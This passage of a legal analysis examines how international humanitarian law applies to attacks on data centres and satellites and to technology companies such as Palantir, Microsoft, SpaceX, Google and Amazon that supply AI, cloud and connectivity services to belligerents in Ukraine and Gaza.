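The second part of the test is harder to apply because cloud providers keep copies of data in several places. Schmitt and Klonowska think that destroying one of several centres still offers a definite, though limited, advantage. Greipl and colleagues are more doubtful because networks can re-route traffic immediately, so an attacker may struggle to show any definite advantage, and without one the centre remains civilian. Their view is more convincing for stored data with good backups than for a centre that runs AI during operations, where even a short delay may matter. It is also weaker if the attacker is destroying the backup sites as well.

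Once armed forces use a shared data centre in a way that meets the test, the whole building becomes a military objective. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm. The United States and Israel take the view that damage to civilian servers inside an indivisible military objective does not count as civilian harm under these rules, but the ICRC considers that it does. An attacker who follows the ICRC's view might therefore have to cut off the military's access with a cyber operation, or hit only part of the site, if either is feasible.

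Both sides of this debate count foreseeable indirect deaths, injuries and damage, for example if a hospital loses a critical service. Inconvenience does not count, so a banking outage matters only if it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts without physical harm, or whether data is an "object". The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) calls for attackers to consider people who depend on the infrastructure for essential services. This is difficult because outsiders seldom know which services a data centre hosts.

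### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, reportedly by a drone that struck nearby. The strikes in the UAE caused a fire and power outages, and the firefighting did further damage. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres were still not working normally on 11 March.

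Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Schmitt and Klonowska point out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before attacking it. They think it more likely that Iran suspected the United States or another enemy of using the sites.

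The US military relies on Amazon's cloud, but Schmitt and Klonowska doubt that it kept data in these buildings. US rules require cloud contractors to store military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception, and the Gulf centres were not on US bases. If American forces used the sites at all, they more likely used them to run AI close to the fighting, where transmission delays matter. Schmitt and Klonowska found no public evidence that any belligerent had done so. If the sites had no military use and almost certainly never would have, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects. Schmitt and Klonowska do not reach a final verdict because so little information is public.

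### Kyiv and commercial satellites

Russia hit data centres in two Kyiv office buildings in September 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The first centre, hit on 25 September, belonged to Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day, a strike forced a Cosmonova centre to shut down and interrupted several television channels. Some Kyiv residents also lost internet access.

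Russia's Defence Ministry said it was striking data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!" Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said all infrastructure was at risk and the authorities were working to protect data centres and keep people connected.

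If Russia's claim is true of a particular centre, that centre probably meets the first part of the test. But the ministry's statement was about data centres in general, and each building needs its own assessment. Datagroup's backups suggest that the first strike gained Russia little, although the law judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand. The "digital detox" post does not help Russia's case, since depriving civilians of the internet is not a military advantage. Russia also had to consider the other people and businesses in the office buildings.

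Russia had made a similar argument about space in October 2022, when Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, warned at the UN that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The same two-part test applies to satellites. A satellite that carries military communications or photographs targets may contribute effectively to military action, but destroying one satellite in a constellation of thousands may achieve almost nothing. If the satellite belongs to a company from a state outside the conflict, the UN Charter may also prohibit the attack.

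### Why a whole company is not a target

On 31 March 2026, the Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets", including Palantir, Microsoft, Google, Intel and Tesla. They accused the firms of helping to design and track assassinations, told employees to evacuate immediately and warned everyone within a kilometre to seek safety.

Under IHL, protection from attack depends on what a particular person is doing and how armed forces use a particular object, not on which company employs the person or owns the object. Even if one Microsoft data centre were running targeting software for Iran's enemies, a Microsoft office in another city would still be a civilian object. Warning people to leave can reduce the harm from a lawful attack, but it does not make civilians or civilian buildings lawful targets.

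Civilians inside a lawful target also remain civilians. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving an ammunition truck from a factory to a port. The truck is a military objective but the driver is not, so an attacker must count the driver's likely death as civilian harm. The same is true of a technician or cleaner in a data centre that an army uses.

### What the ICRC asks of companies

Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, a group of ICRC and academic lawyers, advise companies that serve belligerents to learn the law, understand the risks to their staff, property and customers, and take effective measures to reduce those risks. Greipl and colleagues add in a joint report that companies should train employees whose work relates to armed conflict. Staff need to know that embedding with a military unit could make them lawful targets before they can weigh the risk of doing so.

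The ICRC also wants companies to separate the systems that armed forces use from those that serve civilians, as far as feasible. In its July 2026 working paper, it asks states to take similar measures. Amazon already makes self-contained modular data centres for the US Defense Department, and South Korea keeps sensitive military documents in a dedicated defence centre. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

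Separating military from civilian data can be expensive or technically impossible, and companies may have to arrange some of it before a war begins. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, but lawyers have not settled how far this duty requires states to keep the two kinds of data apart. Some armies also have a reason to share commercial clouds with civilians. Israel argues that these clouds give it computing power and storage that its own data centres cannot match.

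## How do the rules apply to the companies supplying Ukraine and Israel?

The American companies Palantir, Microsoft, Clearview AI and SpaceX have given Ukraine software, cloud storage, face recognition and satellite links. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud services to Israel. The legal consequences depend mainly on how closely each service is tied to particular attacks. Much of the evidence about this comes from the companies themselves or anonymous sources.

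### Palantir in Ukraine

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv in 2022 and offered him the company's software. Ukraine uses Palantir's MetaConstellation to collect and display data on enemy positions from commercial satellites, drones and other sensors (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In early 2023 Karp said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He had a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim does not identify any particular strike.

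The evidence is better for a newer system, Palantir's PRISMA. In May 2026 CNN filmed a Ukrainian military intelligence unit using it to plan long-range drone strikes on Russia. Shevchenko (2026), describing the broadcast for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, writes that PRISMA analyses where Russia intercepted earlier drones, finds likely gaps in its air defences and calculates routes for the next wave.

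According to CNN, Ukrainian officers planned the attack routes and Palantir supplied the tool. The tool's developers therefore resemble weapons designers, who keep their protection from attack. A Palantir employee who sat with the unit and adjusted that night's routes would lose that protection while doing so, because planning the route of a particular attack is about as close to combat as support can get. The unit's command posts and the servers running PRISMA are probably military objectives, but Palantir's office in Kyiv is not one merely because Palantir rents it. Palantir's sales do not make the United States a party to the conflict, though it might become one if it instructed the company to plan strikes.

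In January 2026 Palantir and Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, announced the Dataroom. Ukrainian companies use it to train AI on military data about Russian aerial threats, so that interceptor drones can detect and destroy Shahed-type attack drones. Training a model for later use is too remote from any one attack for the engineers to lose their protection from attack. The Dataroom's servers are more likely to be lawful targets, because a weapons factory can be a military objective and a facility that produces targeting models during a war is arguably similar.

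Karp told investors in February 2025 that Palantir's purpose includes helping its partners "scare enemies and on occasion kill them". *The Technological Republic*, his 2025 book with Nicholas Zamiska, argues that software engineers have a duty to help defend their country. This moral argument for supplying Ukraine does not affect who may be attacked under IHL.

### Microsoft and Clearview in Ukraine

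A week before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country. Microsoft then helped move the data from servers in government buildings to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft also detected destructive malware hours before the invasion and helped Ukraine block it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the move as an evacuation of data and the cyber work as the defence of a country and its civilians. He also disclosed that Microsoft had warned Ukrainian officials about attacks on military institutions and arms manufacturers, so the help was not purely civilian.

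None of this had a documented link to a particular strike, so Microsoft's staff probably kept their protection from attack, unless they defended a military network against a specific Russian operation. Even if a data centre in Poland held Ukrainian military data and met the test for a military objective, Russia would need a justification under the UN Charter for attacking Polish territory.

Clearview, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, gave Ukraine free access in March 2022. Ukrainian officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers, and volunteers contacted some of the families. *The Washington Post* reported more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians in the first 50 days. Identifying the dead causes no military harm, so it is not direct participation. Sending a mother photographs of her son's body raises a separate question about respect for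 the dead.

Clearview also offered its system for screening people at checkpoints. A match there may lead to an arrest, or to the detention of an innocent person if the match is wrong. Hoan Ton-That, the company's chief executive at the time, said that officials should never rely on the software alone to identify someone. If soldiers used a match to find a commander and strike him, the person running the search for that strike could be participating directly in hostilities. The published accounts of Clearview's work in Ukraine describe identification and investigation, not attacks of that kind.

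### Starlink

SpaceX's Starlink satellites connect Ukrainian headquarters, artillery units and drones. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine hoped to attack the Russian fleet. He said coverage had never been active there, disputing early reports that he had switched it off. He wrote that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (Fortune, 2023).

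"Complicit" is the wrong legal term, because complicity requires a wrongful act and a state defending itself may lawfully sink an invader's warships. The legal risk for Musk was that whoever switched on coverage for that raid would have known the target and supplied the link that guided the boats. That looks much more like an integral part of a specific operation than selling an internet connection does.

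There are conflicting accounts of another Starlink outage in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that terminals failed as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, and that Ukrainian officials later said the troops had moved into areas where SpaceX blocked the service to keep Russia from using it. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage during the offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

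SpaceX acted against Russia's use of Starlink in February 2026. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, relayed an account in *The Atlantic* that Ukraine had shown Musk evidence of Russian forces using Starlink to control long-range drones. According to an anonymous source, SpaceX then took about a day to write software that admitted only approved Ukrainian users. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) called losing both services a double blow to Russian troops, but thought neither was irreplaceable.

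On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers reported restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Terminals moving faster than 100 miles (161 km) per hour lost service, which affected strike drones and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian drones. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield and set any limits on it, while an anonymous White House official denied any involvement, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026).

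Nobody has publicly established who gave the order to limit Starlink. Reuters cited three unnamed officials who said it came from inside the White House. According to Kanchwala in *Elon Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Disrupted Ukraine's Drones*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk gave it. Trump denied giving it. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

On 24 October Musk gave a different explanation. He said that Ukraine had broken the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, reported Musk's view that the commercial service is for "civilian or defensive use". Under the published terms, which are stricter, Starlink is "not designed or intended" for defensive weapons either.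 Ukrainian officials disputed that Ukraine had broken the terms, according to AP's *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

Zelenskyy said in late October that Starshield speeds had returned to normal, but on 12 November he reported a new limit along the entire front line (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). SpaceX told Altman that there had been "no change" (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026).

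Musk's distinction between offensive and defensive use matters little under IHL, which defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". A terminal bolted to a strike drone is a military objective even if that use breaches SpaceX's terms.

### Does the power to refuse bring a supplier closer to an attack?

A company's power to stop supplying a belligerent is not enough to make it a direct participant in hostilities. Suppliers usually have that power. For example, a munitions maker can withhold shells and a power company can cut off a base, but neither takes part in every attack that its products make possible.

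A company that uses that power mission by mission is much more involved in any particular attack than one that applies a standing rule, such as no coverage in Crimea. If it hears the plan for a raid, considers it and switches on the service, it has made a decision about that raid. Its employees know what harm will follow and provide something the operation needs.

Refusing to help one side does not amount to participating in hostilities for the other. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who declines to act as an informant or lookout for one side does not harm that side in the relevant sense, whatever the motive. By analogy, Musk did not join Russia's side by denying Ukraine coverage near Sevastopol. Locking Russian users out in 2026 is a harder case, because SpaceX changed a service already in use in order to disrupt Russian operations. Since those users had no right to the service, the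 lockout still seems closer to withholding help than to sabotage.

The power to refuse may matter more for the United States. If Musk is right that the government controls Starshield, the link that guides some Ukrainian strike drones is a government service rather than a private sale. That alone does not show that American officials know about particular strikes. But if the White House adjusted the service to influence which targets Ukraine attacked, the United States would have had some say in Ukraine's operations. That is relevant to Wentker's coordination requirement, although a limit that prevents strikes does not itself harm Russia.

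Checking how a customer uses a service helps a company prevent violations, but approving individual operations brings its staff closer to the fighting. Palantir has tried to reassure its European customers by giving up some control over its product. It said in October 2026 that it could not shut off NATO's AI system, according to Euronews' *Palantir says NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’* (2026). But a supplier that cannot shut off its product also cannot stop a customer from misusing it.

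### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known AI targeting systems in Gaza appear to be Israel's own. One of them, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 per year previously.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, which assesses people, in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. The army approved its use after a sample check suggested it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. Two said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths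 for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that the military did not permit strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. If the officers' account is accurate, the checks were too weak to satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether a particular strike was unlawful would still depend on what the attackers knew about it.

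*The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender. No public evidence shows that a foreign supplier built or ran Lavender or Gospel. Palantir agreed in January 2024 to support Israel's defence ministry in "war-related missions", but says it has no connection to either system.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The evidence about cloud services is stronger. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's AI services after October 2023. The military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which intelligence officers could then check against Israel's own targeting systems.

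Microsoft said in May 2025 that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that Israel had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also said that it had given Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, largely in the Netherlands. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped the army prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft ordered a second review. In September, Smith announced that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. The reviewers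 relied on Microsoft's own records and did not read the customer's data, so they confirmed that the unit used the services but not that the calls had led to any strike.

Microsoft's staff do not lose their protection from attack by storing recordings, because storage is too remote from the fighting. They could lose it by helping an analyst search the archive to locate someone for an imminent strike. A data centre used to select targets could be a military objective, though attacking one in the Netherlands would raise the same UN Charter problem as an attack in Poland. Hosting Microsoft's building does not make the Netherlands a party to the conflict, because renting out storage there is Microsoft's act, not the state's.

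### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google says that Nimbus is not for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But Israel's government announced at the start that the defence establishment would use it, and *Time* reported in 2024 that the defence ministry had its own entry point to Google's cloud. These accounts could all be true if the ministry uses Nimbus only for administration, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

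The contract may also leave Google and Amazon little power to intervene. *The Guardian* and its partners reported in October 2025 that it bars the two companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. Microsoft, which lost the bid, remained free to cut off a unit. If the report is right, Google and Amazon accepted a military customer whose misuse they can't stop, which is hard to reconcile with careful due diligence.

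Staff at both companies have objected since 2021. After sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California in April 2024, police arrested nine people and Google dismissed about 50, by the organisers' count. The protests do not affect anyone's status under IHL, but they make it harder for executives to claim they had no warning.

No published evidence links Nimbus itself to a particular strike. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli military intelligence stored surveillance data from Gaza on Amazon's cloud and that this had occasionally helped to confirm airstrikes, but did not establish that the data was stored under Nimbus.

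### When would a supplying state be complicit?

A supplying state's aid must have contributed significantly to a particular violation, though it need not have been essential. Passing on the location of a family home that the partner then bombs unlawfully would usually be enough. General data storage is a weaker case unless the stored data helped select the target.

The state must also know enough about what its partner is doing. News reports that some Israeli strikes were unlawful do not prove that the state knew the next one would be. But if a government receives credible reports of a recurring method of attack and supplies more data for it without asking questions, it risks a finding of wilful blindness, which Milanovic would treat as enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

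Milanovic notes that the general complicity rule covers only positive acts, so merely failing to stop Microsoft from providing Azure would not normally make the Dutch government complicit. The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions could still require it to question the company or restrict the service. States have a separate duty not to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a fundamental rule. The ICJ advised in July 2024 that states must not help to maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. That duty could cover a state that supplied surveillance tools for the West Bank.

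Export controls often use a lower standard than complicity, because officials must act before any violation occurs. EU rules require governments to refuse military exports if there is a clear risk that the recipient will use them in serious violations of IHL. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court found such a risk and ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The Supreme Court held in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence.

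These controls apply poorly to cloud services. The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional weapons, ammunition and parts, and the US Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. A government may therefore review a shipment of aircraft parts without reviewing a contract to process intercepted calls.

A state can be complicit in another state's violation without being a party to an armed conflict, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a state stores intercepted calls for an ally, knowing that interrogators use them to choose prisoners to torture. It is complicit in torture but has not joined any fighting. If a state instead gives Ukraine the position of a Russian missile launcher, and Ukraine lawfully destroys the launcher, the state could be a party to the conflict under Schmitt's and Wentker's tests. It would not be complicit,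 however, because helping a victim of aggression hit a lawful target does not assist a wrongful act.

### Can companies or executives be liable?

The rules on state complicity do not bind companies. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should investigate and reduce the harm linked to their services, with extra care in conflict zones. Civil claims depend on national law and may succeed without proof of a war crime, for example if a company has processed personal data unlawfully.

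The International Criminal Court can try executives but not companies. Under its statute, a person who aids a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which is difficult to prove against a seller whose motive is profit. National courts may accept knowledge instead of purpose. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court upheld the conviction of the businessman Frans van Anraat for complicity in war crimes. He had sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical for making mustard gas. A cloud executive has a stronger defence than van Anraat because Azure has many lawful uses, but that defence weakens once the executive knows what a particular customer is doing with it.

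The power to refuse matters here too. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying poison gas to Auschwitz when they knew the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician after hearing that his knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply.
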